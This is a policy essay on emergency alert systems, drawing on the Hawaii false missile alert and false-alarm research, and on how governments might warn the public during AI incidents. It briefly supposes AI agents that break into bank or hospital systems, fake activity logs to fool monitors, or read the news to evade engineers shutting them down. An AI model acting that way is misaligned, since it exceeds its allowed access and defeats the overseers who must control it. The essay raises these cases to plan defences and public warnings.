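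American alerts pass through a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which checks that the sender is authorised and forwards the message to phone companies and broadcasters. Phone companies join voluntarily, and their customers can switch off every kind of alert except national ones. The president, the head of FEMA or someone the president designates can send a national alert, but nobody has done so except as a test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025). The law lets the president send one "at and for such times as he may determine", so it sets hardly any threshold.

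An ordinary warning of danger must meet a stricter standard. Federal rules require the threat to be severe, under way or expected soon, and either observed or "likely", defined as a probability above 50%. Agencies apply this standard loosely, since they send tornado warnings to phones even though about three-quarters of those warnings turn out to be false alarms.

The US phone alert system sent more than 35,000 alerts in roughly its first five years, over 33,000 of them from the National Weather Service, according to Fowlkes's (2018) testimony to Congress, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*. Fowlkes was then a senior official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. To make alerts more relevant, the FCC ordered the companies to keep each one within a tenth of a mile of the target area.

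Britain uses its system far less. The system began in April 2023, and the government's list, *Past alerts*, shows that it had sent real alerts on only six occasions by January 2026. Duty staff at the Cabinet Office write the message and a senior official approves it. A minister must also approve any alert to more than a million people.

EU law requires member states to have a public warning system that can reach people through their phones, but each country decides who sends the alerts. If a Dublin company's AI agent endangered people in four countries, the company would therefore need four governments to send alerts, and each might judge the danger differently.

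### When Britain decided not to send one

Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official responsible for British alerts, told the same committee that there was "no defined threshold" but four conditions applied. Lives must be at risk, not simply property. The danger must have geographical boundaries. The message must contain a specific action for people to take, and the need for it must be urgent.

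Plymouth met all four in February 2024, when a military convoy was about to carry an unexploded wartime bomb through the city. The alert told people to stay away from the route between 2pm and about 5pm.

Cases where officials decided against an alert show more about the threshold for sending one. *Southport riots were considered for emergency alerts* (Manning, 2026) reports a list of incidents considered for alerts, which the Press Association obtained under freedom of information law. In May 2024 the parasite cryptosporidium got into the water supply around Brixham, in Devon, making hundreds of people ill and putting some in hospital. The Cabinet Office considered sending an alert telling 40,000 people to boil their water, but did not send it.

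Manning gives no official reason. The area was limited, the need was urgent, and people knew how to boil water, so the first condition was probably the one in doubt. Cryptosporidium usually causes an illness that passes, though it can kill people with weak immune systems. American rules would have required an urgent notice, though not necessarily a phone alert. The two countries differ more on whether contaminated water justifies a phone alert than on whether people should be told about it.

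The government also considered alerts about falling debris from an 11-tonne Chinese rocket, possible power cuts in Northern Ireland and the riots of August 2024. An alert about the rocket was hard to justify because the chance of it hitting Britain was very low, nobody could say where it would land, and people could have done little in response. It came down about 1,200 miles south of New Zealand.

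Most AI incidents would also fail Britain's test. The attack on Hugging Face put no lives at risk and had no geographical boundary, and the people affected mostly needed to change credentials, which could wait an hour or two. An incident in which an agent took over a water plant's chemical controls would easily pass.

### What the message should say

Researchers broadly agree that a warning should identify its source, the hazard, the place, the time and the protective action. In January 2025, Britain's Environment Agency issued an alert with all five. It warned that severe flooding was happening "now" at a named caravan park near Barrow upon Soar. It also gave the street and postcode of a rest centre that had opened at the Methodist Church Hall, and told people to go there if it was safe.

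Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give a bad example, written for a simulated train crash in an invented Missouri county. It has all five elements too, but tells people in "ERZ" sectors 7A and 7B to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning that they should stay indoors because ammonia is leaking. Residents would have to know the abbreviations and the sector map to work out that the message applied to their own house. Warnings about AI incidents could easily make the same mistake. A programmer would understand "Revoke your OAuth tokens", but most other people would need to be told which button to press.

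An alert's length limits how much it can tell people. Researchers at START, a University of Maryland centre that studies terrorism and responses to it, ran experiments in which people read mock alerts about a terrorist attack involving radiation. The alerts had 90 characters (the American limit at the time), 140 or 1,380. The longest did best at helping people understand and believe the warning and decide what to do. The participants were not in danger, and someone woken at 3am may read less patiently, but the result makes sense because a fuller message leaves people with less to check before they act. In 2016 the FCC decided to raise the limit to 360 characters and allow links.

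### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

In 2017, as North Korea tested missiles, Hawaii's emergency management agency began practising for an attack. On the morning of January 13, 2018, the night supervisor ran a missile drill during the shift change, having mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes earlier. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the night staff and was not in the room when it began.

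The drill began with a recording that contained the word "exercise" three times but also included the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer on the day shift thought the attack was real. At 8:07 he sent an alert to phones, radios and televisions across the state: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

State officials first said that someone had pressed the wrong button. Later, the officer's written statement came out, saying he had believed the attack was real. The difference affects which safeguards would have worked. A screen asking "Are you sure?" can stop an accidental click, but this officer meant to send the alert. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators on the FCC's behalf that the officer was the only one who had misunderstood, so requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert.

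Staff realised the mistake within minutes but took much longer to correct it, according to the timeline in Civil Beat's *Tick Tock of Terror* (2018) and later reporting by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out |
| 8:09 | Governor David Ige learns that it is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | Ige shares it on Twitter, after a delay because he didn't know his password |
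| 8:30 | State officials ask FEMA how to send a correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones |

A missile would have taken 12 to 15 minutes to arrive. The agency issued its first public correction at about the time people expected the missile to hit, and it sent a correction to phones 25 minutes later.

The correction was delayed mainly because nobody had prepared for a false alarm. The governor ordered a review from a Hawaii National Guard general, and the resulting report, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), found that staff had to create a new code in the system before they could send the correction. The agency's checklist had no step for notifying its press officer. State officials also believed they needed FEMA's permission, although a FEMA spokesperson told the Hawai’i Free Press, a local news site, that they did not. Meanwhile, the phone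 networks were so busy that senior officials couldn't reach one another, and more than 5,000 calls overwhelmed the 911 service on Oahu.

After the false alert, Hawaii's emergency management agency suspended its drills, required two people to approve every alert and test, and installed a cancellation message that staff can send within seconds. It fired the officer who sent the alert and suspended another official, and two more resigned. The FCC advised agencies everywhere to correct a false alert through the same channels that carried it and to practise on a closed system. It also told them to stop saying "This is not a drill" in drills, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

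A law requiring public warnings about AI incidents should also cover corrections. If a company or agency wrongly told a million people to stop using a hospital's website, it would need to know who must withdraw the message, how, and how soon.

### What people did with the warning

Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, reviewed media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. Of these, 136 took some protective action, 18 said they did not know what to do and 16 did nothing. Seven of the 16 thought nothing could help, and four doubted the alert because they heard no sirens.

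The figure of 136 overstates compliance because it includes people who called or texted their families. Only 43 described trying to shelter in the building they were in. Journalists also tend to interview people with a story to tell. A team led by Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher, questioned residents directly and found that most did not seek shelter at once. They first looked for more information, mainly from news outlets and social media, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. The researchers did not regard this as panic.

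The message helps explain the delay. At 88 characters, it filled almost all the space that phones then allowed, and it used 20 of them for "This is not a drill." It left out its source, when the missile would land and what counted as shelter, though many people on the islands had no idea where to go. People checked the warning because this information was missing, and their search took up much of the time they would have had if the missile had been real.

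Many residents believed the alert, partly because they had been reading about North Korea for months. Gissing and Avci concluded that earlier public discussion had prepared people to take it seriously. People might at first be more likely to doubt an alert about an AI agent, at least if they had never heard that such an incident could happen.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

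One Hawaii resident told reporters, "I would have to think twice before acting on any future advisory" (MPR News, *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency*, 2018). Forecasters also worry about this reaction. If it is common, a law that requires warnings on weak evidence could lead to deaths later, when people ignore a real warning.

Tornadoes provide the best data on false alarms, because the National Weather Service issues many warnings and records which ones a tornado followed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were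 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher.

Those effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. For each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm rate, the odds that a resident took protective action fell by about 2%. On that estimate, the odds would be about a third lower in a county where 80% of warnings were false than in one where 60% were.

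This result is odd because the respondents had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 out of 10, though in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Perhaps people can grow less responsive without being able to say why, or the counties may have differed in some other way the survey missed. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about their finding.

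*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the average in their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning.

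Those statements should carry less weight, because people like to think they will behave sensibly. Lim and colleagues also asked about past tornadoes that respondents might have remembered poorly, while Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent warning. But earlier research on hurricanes and floods also mostly found that false alarms had little effect, and an experiment on winter weather warnings found that modestly reducing false alarms did not make people significantly more likely to comply.

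The studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably weaken responses to tornado warnings, though the size of the effect is not well known. This is a good reason to make warnings more accurate but a poor reason to withhold them, since research cited by Lim and colleagues shows that missed tornadoes also reduce trust in forecasters. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the harm from more false alarms roughly cancels the benefit of catching more tornadoes, so the Weather Service could not save lives simply by issuing warnings more or less readily.

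AI warnings would start at a disadvantage because they would have no track record, whereas people in Alabama have seen tornadoes follow warnings. One early false alarm could make up half the record. In DeYoung's study, people expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings. A false AI alert might therefore mainly reduce trust in later AI alerts and have little effect on trust in flood warnings, though what people expect to trust is weak evidence of what they will do.

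Some people will also turn alerts off. William Wragg, who chaired the parliamentary committee, admitted doing so before Britain's first national test. If a false alarm annoys someone into doing the same, they will miss every later alert, about floods as well as AI.

Explaining a false alarm may limit the damage it does. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause. The Weather Service has no routine way of telling the public which kind they have had. An agency that issued AI warnings could publish the evidence for each one within a day or two, so that people could judge whether the warning was reasonable.

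### Why most alerts could be false

Even an accurate screening system produces mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose officials receive reports of 1,000 suspected AI incidents a year, and two of them require the public to act. A screen that catches 95% of the real emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of the other reports would produce about 20 false alarms a year and about two correct ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

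On average, the screen would flag 1.9 real emergencies and about 20 false ones a year. If every flag led to an alert, a person who received one would have roughly a 9% chance of being in danger. Tornado warnings, which have a poor reputation, are right about 25% of the time.

Now suppose that a second team checks each flag against different evidence before anyone sends an alert. If a screen flags trouble at a water plant, for example, someone phones the plant and asks the staff to test the water. Say this check confirms 95% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms.

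| | Real alerts a year | False alerts a year | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen only | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| With a second check on separate evidence | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |
| With a second check that shares half of the first screen's errors | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

The second check removes 19 of the 20 false alerts, but it takes time and makes officials miss more real emergencies, about one every five years instead of one every ten. Spending ten minutes on a phone call would probably be worth it for a poisoned water supply but would not be for a missile, which is partly why Hawaii let one person send the alert.

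The last row of the table is the most worrying. Two checks are better than one only if they can be wrong in different ways. If both teams read the same activity logs, and an agent has faked them or a faulty monitor has filled them with nonsense, the second team will tend to repeat the first team's mistake. Hawaii's two-person rule has the same weakness, because two officers who hear the same confusing recording could both believe it.

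With these numbers, reducing false alarms would raise the chance that an alert is real much more than catching more emergencies would. Catching 99% of emergencies instead of 95% would leave that chance at about 9%. Cutting the share of non-emergencies wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 49%.

A 9% chance can be enough to justify a warning if the protective action disrupts little. Asking people not to use one app for an hour is a minor inconvenience, even if it turns out to be unnecessary 10 times out of 11. But it would be reckless to ask a hospital to move its patients on the same odds, as the deaths after Fukushima suggest. Officials could still receive all 22 flags, whatever the odds.

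### A sample alert, and where it fails

Imagine that criminals have taken control of the customer phone line of an invented bank. Callers hear an AI voice that sounds like a member of staff and asks for their passcodes. A county could send this alert:

> Franklin County Emergency Management: Criminals took over Tamarind Bank's phone line at 9 AM today. They are using an AI voice posing as bank staff to get callers' passcodes and empty their accounts. Do not call the bank or give anyone a code by phone. If you gave a code today, freeze your account in the bank's app or go to a branch now. The next update is at 1 PM.

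The message is 345 characters long, which just fits the American limit. It includes a source, a hazard, a start time and two actions, one for everyone and one for people the criminals have already contacted. It mentions AI only because a caller might otherwise trust a familiar, fluent voice. The advice would be the same if the impostor were human.

The weak element is place. The bank's customers are scattered, so the county would disturb thousands of people who bank elsewhere and miss customers in the next state. Britain would not send it, because only money is at risk. The American rules count threats to property, so an official could make a case for it there, but the bank should message its own customers first. A county alert makes more sense if the bank can't, for example because the attackers control its texts as well. (Customers would also need some way to tell that the alert was not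 another trick.)

Now change the facts. An AI agent has been inside the bank's phone system, nobody knows what it copied, and the bank has already shut the line down. A draft alert might read:

> Franklin County Emergency Management: An AI agent has entered Tamarind Bank's phone system. The bank is investigating. It is not known whether customers are affected. No action is needed now.

The second message is accurate and names a source, a hazard and a place, but it would probably do more harm than silence over the next few hours. People would hear a siren that signals them to act, then read that they should not. Harris illustrated the problem for the committee with an old joke by the comedian Michael Flanders about an airport sign that warns of low-flying aircraft: "What are you supposed to do? Take your hat off?" Many people would still look for something to do. They would call the bank,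 whose line is down, or 911, which people with a real emergency need, and some would withdraw their savings.

The second alert lacks a protective action, and nobody has one to offer, so rewriting it would not fix it. The bank should instead publish what it knows and tell its regulator. If investigators later found that the agent had copied passcodes, customers would have something to do, and the bank could notify each of them about which code to change.

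## Proposals for warning the public in an AI emergency

Since 2024, researchers, think tanks and former officials have published many plans for AI emergencies. Most focus on how companies should report an incident to the government and what the government could then make them do. Very few explain how anyone would tell the public.

### Plans written for officials

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how the US federal government could better detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI. Later planners have mostly worried about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer constrain an AI system that acts on its own. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency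 response. It recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures and that governments consider requiring incident reports. Its summary makes recommendations to governments, developers and researchers, but none concerns messages to the public.

RAND also ran exercises in which participants responded to an imagined robot insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that the participants afterwards wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber events, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan written before a crisis.

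The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that the UK government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Under its proposals, which Gevao summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the government. TIME suggested that other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies might copy the idea. The think tank also wants regular tests of a "whole of society" response, which could include practice warnings, although the only participants Gevao mentions are leading AI companies. If a minister switched off a model during a crisis, someone would need to tell the clinics and schools that relied on it.

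In Australia, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors object to handling AI incidents under the country's cybersecurity arrangements, which define an incident by its effect on the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that coached someone in making a biological weapon would affect none of these. Their *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published by Open Forum, proposes a plan that would introduce AI companies, data centre operators and emergency officials to one another in advance and settle who can order what. They want Australia to follow China, whose emergency law requires local officials to warn the public about many dangers, but they don't mention that requirement or propose one like it.

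In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compares the July attack on Hugging Face to the scattered intelligence that officials had before September 11, 2001. She wants the federal government to convene a weekly council on AI risks, where intelligence chiefs and technical leaders from the AI companies would review incidents and near misses and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. They would then send a classified assessment to one White House official with the authority to act.

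This might well have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff were treating each sign of trouble separately. But the assessment would be secret, so an official who wanted to warn a county about a threat to its water would first have to get the information declassified or find another source.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) has the clearest proposal for what should count as an incident. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a set of claims, each with evidence, that the model is safe to release. Any event that weakened one of the claims would be an incident, even if nobody had been hurt. If a company had claimed that its model could not help amateurs break into computers, and an amateur then used it to do so, the company would have 24 hours to tell a government agency, which would coordinate the response.

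The focus on officials is reasonable up to a point, since only the developer can revoke an agent's credentials and only a government can order a data centre to shut down. But the response to an AI emergency can itself endanger people. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts such emergencies into three classes. In the mildest, officials isolate the system and watch it more closely. In the next, they shut down parts of the network. In the worst, they cut off electricity, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction. He notes that losing power could affect life support equipment. People who depend on that equipment would need to know about the power cut more than about the AI, and officials would have to tell them before the phone network went down.

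### Proposals that reach ordinary people

Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, asks in a TIME opinion article, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, who would speak to people "when false messages are flooding their feeds". He wants governments to register trusted senders and alert templates in advance, so that official messages can still get through when systems are unstable. He also wants authenticated broadcasts by radio and other analogue methods, and a contact point in every country, available day and night.

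A register of senders would give phone companies and broadcasters a list of who may issue an alert. Officials could also prepare message templates with blanks to fill in, and test them on ordinary readers before an emergency. Hawaii's emergency staff took 38 minutes to correct a false missile alert in 2018, and spent part of that time creating a code for the cancellation because nobody had prepared one.

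Truby would put the United Nations in charge, partly because an AI emergency could cross borders and partly to include countries without much AI expertise. That may suit the events he has in mind, which are too big for any one country to handle, but it would be a slow way to warn a single city. A country could start on the register and the templates now, without the UN.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, studied the false information that follows a crisis by interviewing 25 experts and simulating an incident. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that they identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024, including the Southport murders and the attack at Bondi Beach, in which AI tools had spread or created misleading material. The researchers want the government to set thresholds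 for intervening and to arrange in advance to share data with AI companies.

They also recommend that chatbots show a prominent warning when someone asks about an event that is still unfolding. The warning would be about the chatbot's limitations, but the same space could carry an official alert. The alert would reach people while they were looking for confirmation, as most people do before acting on a warning.

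### What a severity scale can and can't decide

Many planners want a severity scale for AI incidents, and several now exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 means signs of trouble have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The institute's *Q&A* says the levels should help policymakers judge when to intervene. The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to place on this scale, because it began in a controlled test and ended inside another company's live systems.

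*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tests it on real cases. Its eight criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. Officials would skip most of these criteria and escalate at once, without waiting for harm, if a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, if thieves copied a model's weights or if a developer lost control of a model. The researchers borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox.

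They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and asked what officials would have done with the evidence available at the time. The criteria led them to escalate five incidents, share information about two and discard three. The criteria worked well for sudden events with an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack.

Slow harms were harder to judge against the threshold. At the peak of one incident, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was producing about 6,700 sexual or otherwise intimate images an hour of people who had not consented. No single image would have ranked as a severe incident, and the case met the threshold only because the researchers had a rule that grouped incidents with a common cause. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such harm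 has no start date, and a warning triggered by its presence would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating it as banks treat fraud, by accepting that some always occurs and raising the alarm when the rate changes abnormally.

One of the three discarded cases was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. Discarding it is defensible if the question is whether other governments need to get involved. But if the police thought the poison was in a particular market, the shoppers there would need to know, even if no other country did.

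Severity is also the wrong measure for deciding whether to send an alert. Stolen model weights might rank far above one contaminated well, but only the well's users could act on an alert right away. Severity scales written for national planners can start too high to be useful to a town. The lowest of the three levels in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) is already a national or systemic crisis.

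In the same paper, Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against imagined scenarios. They judged that 12 of the 13 would not be available in time unless officials had prepared them. The ratings came from a small team that considers them tentative, but Hawaii's experience supports the same conclusion. A law that gave the job of warning people to an office that had never practised would probably not work.

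### The case for a legal duty

On the morning of April 16, 2007, a student at Virginia Tech, an American university, shot two people in a dormitory. The university emailed the campus more than two hours later. Within about 15 minutes of the email, the student attacked a classroom building and killed 30 more people. Officials had suspected that the first shooting was a domestic dispute and that the gunman had left.

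Congress responded in 2008 by requiring colleges to notify their campuses immediately when they confirm an emergency that threatens people's health or safety. Colleges can withhold the warning only if it would hinder efforts to help a victim or contain the emergency.

The delayed warning at Virginia Tech is the best argument for a duty to warn. Officials were not hiding anything, and their theory about the gunman was plausible. But students could have locked their doors or stayed at home, and they lost that chance because officials waited to be sure. An AI company that finds one of its agents inside a hospital's systems will also have plausible reasons to wait, and may have a financial reason as well. Under a legal duty to warn, its staff would know that doubt does not excuse waiting.

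American law on chemical leaks applies similar reasoning to companies. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required companies to notify state and local emergency planners immediately when dangerous chemicals escape beyond their site. The notice must cover the known health risks and the precautions people should take, including evacuation. It gives officials most of what they need to warn the public, which an incident report under California's SB 53 does not.

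The law also limits confidentiality. In 1976, in a case about a patient who had threatened to kill a woman, the California Supreme Court decided that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. It wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It is hard to see why a company's secrets should get more protection than a patient's.

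Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that the victims of AI harms are often outsiders, groups or society at large. Many of these people have no relationship with the company responsible, so competition and contracts don't protect them.

Disclosure duties can also produce generic statements. After the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to list these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the lists became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer breaches. Something similar may be happening with AI, which 72% of S&P 500 companies named as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. A duty to warn would need to be tied to a specific event and require specific advice, or companies could meet it by repeating the same text.

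### The "right to warn" letter

Some of the strongest demands for openness have come from AI company employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have extensive information about the dangers of their systems but only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. They added that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from disclosing this information themselves, and that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many AI risks were legal.

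They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. These measures would have let people speak out, but would not have obliged the companies themselves to disclose anything.

Lawmakers have since given them part of what they wanted, including the protections in SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, and RAND researchers have recommended similar safeguards. But California's law protects reports to the authorities, so an employee who goes to the press about a legal but frightening risk might still not be protected.

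Even if employees were fully protected, their reports would be more useful for giving officials information that a company has withheld than for warning the public. An employee can tell a newspaper that a model is dangerous, but can't send an alert to every phone in a county and may not know which area is at risk.

### Would a warning help attackers?

In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of products. Attackers began scanning the internet for it within hours. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, later found that someone had been exploiting the flaw nine days before the disclosure, but it saw no mass attacks until afterward. The announcement helped attackers, but it also let thousands of companies find and fix a flaw that at least one intruder was already using.

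The same choice will come up with AI systems, and the usual compromise is to tell people what to do without describing the weakness. A short delay can also be right, provided the company doesn't make that decision. When a cyberattack on a public company is serious enough to matter to investors, the US Attorney General can initially postpone its disclosure for up to 30 days if disclosing it would endanger national security or public safety. That is a sensible model, though 30 days would be far too long to wait to warn someone whose bank account is at risk.

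An AI agent that is still at large may be able to read the news, and a public message about how engineers plan to cut it off could help it avoid them. Officials might reasonably block its access before issuing the message if that takes ten minutes, but they would have a much weaker case for waiting if it takes a week.

### When nobody knows the cause

When Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, many people suspected a cyberattack. The Spanish government published its explanation, a failure to control voltage on the grid, seven weeks later. Residents had to make decisions, such as whether to use a lift, without that explanation.

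Truby expects an AI emergency to look at first like an ordinary outage or security failure, and he would let governments act when AI is only one of several plausible causes. That makes sense for warnings because the advice to the public rarely depends on the cause. Gomez and colleagues first test whether AI was a cause, allowing different levels of confidence. This is fine for deciding which regulator should investigate, but if it had to be settled before a warning, people could be harmed while experts argued.

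The cause of an emergency sometimes changes the advice people need. If an AI system is impersonating the police by phone, people need to know that a familiar voice doesn't prove who is calling. Officials can include this in a warning as soon as they have good reason to think AI is the cause, and correct it later if they are wrong.

### When there is nothing to do

The second Tamarind Bank alert gave people no way to protect themselves. Officials can avoid this mistake by first drafting the sentence that tells people what to do, and not sending the alert if they can't complete it.

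A company might wrongly conclude that people can do nothing about an incident. Suppose a chatbot company leaked conversations that included no passwords or card numbers. Its security team might see no step for users to take, but someone who had told the chatbot about a plan to leave a violent partner would want to know that night. The company can't judge what every person could do with the information, which is a reason to notify the people affected even when it has little general advice to give.

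### Fake alerts and dead channels

On July 29, 2025, an earthquake off Russia set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. AI-generated videos of giant waves spread within minutes, and some drew millions of views. Grok falsely told users that the alerts had been cancelled. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025) describes these events and adds that once people know convincing fakes exist, they find it easier to dismiss a real warning as fake.

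Criminals could also fake the alert itself. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that cheap radio equipment could send false presidential alerts to nearby phones.

If officials never sent real alerts for fear of fakes, people would see only the fakes. Beaty recommends that agencies digitally sign their images and posts so that people can check where they came from. He also wants agencies to announce the "all clear" as deliberately as the original warning, which would have made Grok's mistake easier to spot. Speed also matters, because half of the engagement with a viral post can happen in under two hours. Social networks could put official alerts at the top of search results about the event and add a step before people can share an unverified post.

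In some emergencies the phones won't work at all. Crisis Response Journal's *When AI becomes* advises organisations to arrange face-to-face and analogue communication in advance, and Truby prefers radio for the same reason. Battery radios and notices on fire station doors are both cheap, but people have to know to look for the notices there.

### What American free speech law allows

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a state can require a business to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In 2018 it struck down a notice that California had imposed on anti-abortion pregnancy centres, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

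Mandatory warnings can run into legal trouble when the facts are in dispute. In 2023 a federal appeals court stopped California from requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because most regulators did not think it caused cancer. The next year the same court held that California probably could not make online companies write reports on how their products might harm children, because that forced them to give opinions.

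A law could probably require a developer to tell someone, "Our software entered your account on July 10; change your password." A law requiring the developer to announce that its model might cause a catastrophe would be harder to defend, because experts disagree about that risk and the company may sincerely reject the claim.

Officials can avoid most of this problem by writing the public warning themselves, because the First Amendment restricts what the government can force others to say, not what it says itself. Companies would still have to supply the information, and they might challenge a demand for their opinions about future risks. A demand for facts, such as which systems an AI agent had entered and when, should be much easier to defend.

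### An illustration: one duty in three tiers

The following illustrative design separates reporting to officials, notifying the people affected and warning everyone in an area. No legislature has adopted it, and its deadlines are judgements that lawmakers would need to test in exercises.

| | Report to officials | Notice to people affected | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company reasonably believes that its AI has escaped its control or put people in serious danger, or that someone has stolen a model's weights | An incident has put identifiable people's accounts, data, money or health at risk | Credible evidence of danger to life or essential services, whatever the cause, and something people can do now |
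| Issuer | The developer or the operator, whichever learns first | The company that can contact them | A named emergency official, with a named backup |
| Deadline | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at risk | 24 hours after identifying the people | 30 minutes to decide, then 15 to send |
| Audience | A warning centre with staff on duty day and night | Those people, customers or not | Everyone in the area at risk |
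| Channel | Phone, then a secure form | Direct message and a matching web page | Phone alert, radio, television and sirens |
| Required content | What happened, who may be in danger and what they could do | What happened, what to do and how to check that the notice is genuine | Source, hazard, place, time, action and next update |
| Grounds for delay | None | An official agrees that notice would help an intruder, for up to 72 hours | Sending it would put more people in danger |
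| Correction | As soon as the facts change | Within 24 hours of finding a mistake | Within 10 minutes, through the same channels |

A company could pay a fine for reporting late, but it should pay nothing for a prompt report that turns out to be wrong, or staff will start waiting for certainty again. If the named official hasn't decided whether to issue a warning after 30 minutes, the decision passes to a backup official, because in both Flint and Fukushima each office left the announcement to another. Whoever decides against a warning writes down why.

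The public warning applies "whatever the cause" so that nobody has to prove AI was involved. It also gives officials no new powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of AI will lead governors to declare emergencies too readily and then suspend laws or seize property. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. It proposes requiring objective, verifiable findings before a governor can use such powers. A warning needs a lower standard of evidence because people can ignore it, and lawmakers should make clear that sending one does not declare an emergency.

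### A wave of voice-cloning fraud

Suppose criminals start phoning people across one state, using cloned voices of their relatives to ask for money. Banks there usually hear of about 50 such calls a week, but one week they hear of 600. Most victims lose a few thousand dollars.

The illustrative duty would work badly here. The criminals may be running a free voice model on their own computers, in which case no developer would know about the fraud or have anything to report. Each bank sees only its own customers, so the fraud looks like a temporary rise in losses. A phone alert would be hard to justify because nobody's life is in danger.

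One fix would be to require banks to send weekly counts to the state, with a trigger when the total passes, say, three times its usual level. The trigger would sometimes go off by mistake, for example when a television report prompts more people to come forward, so someone should call a few banks before acting on it.

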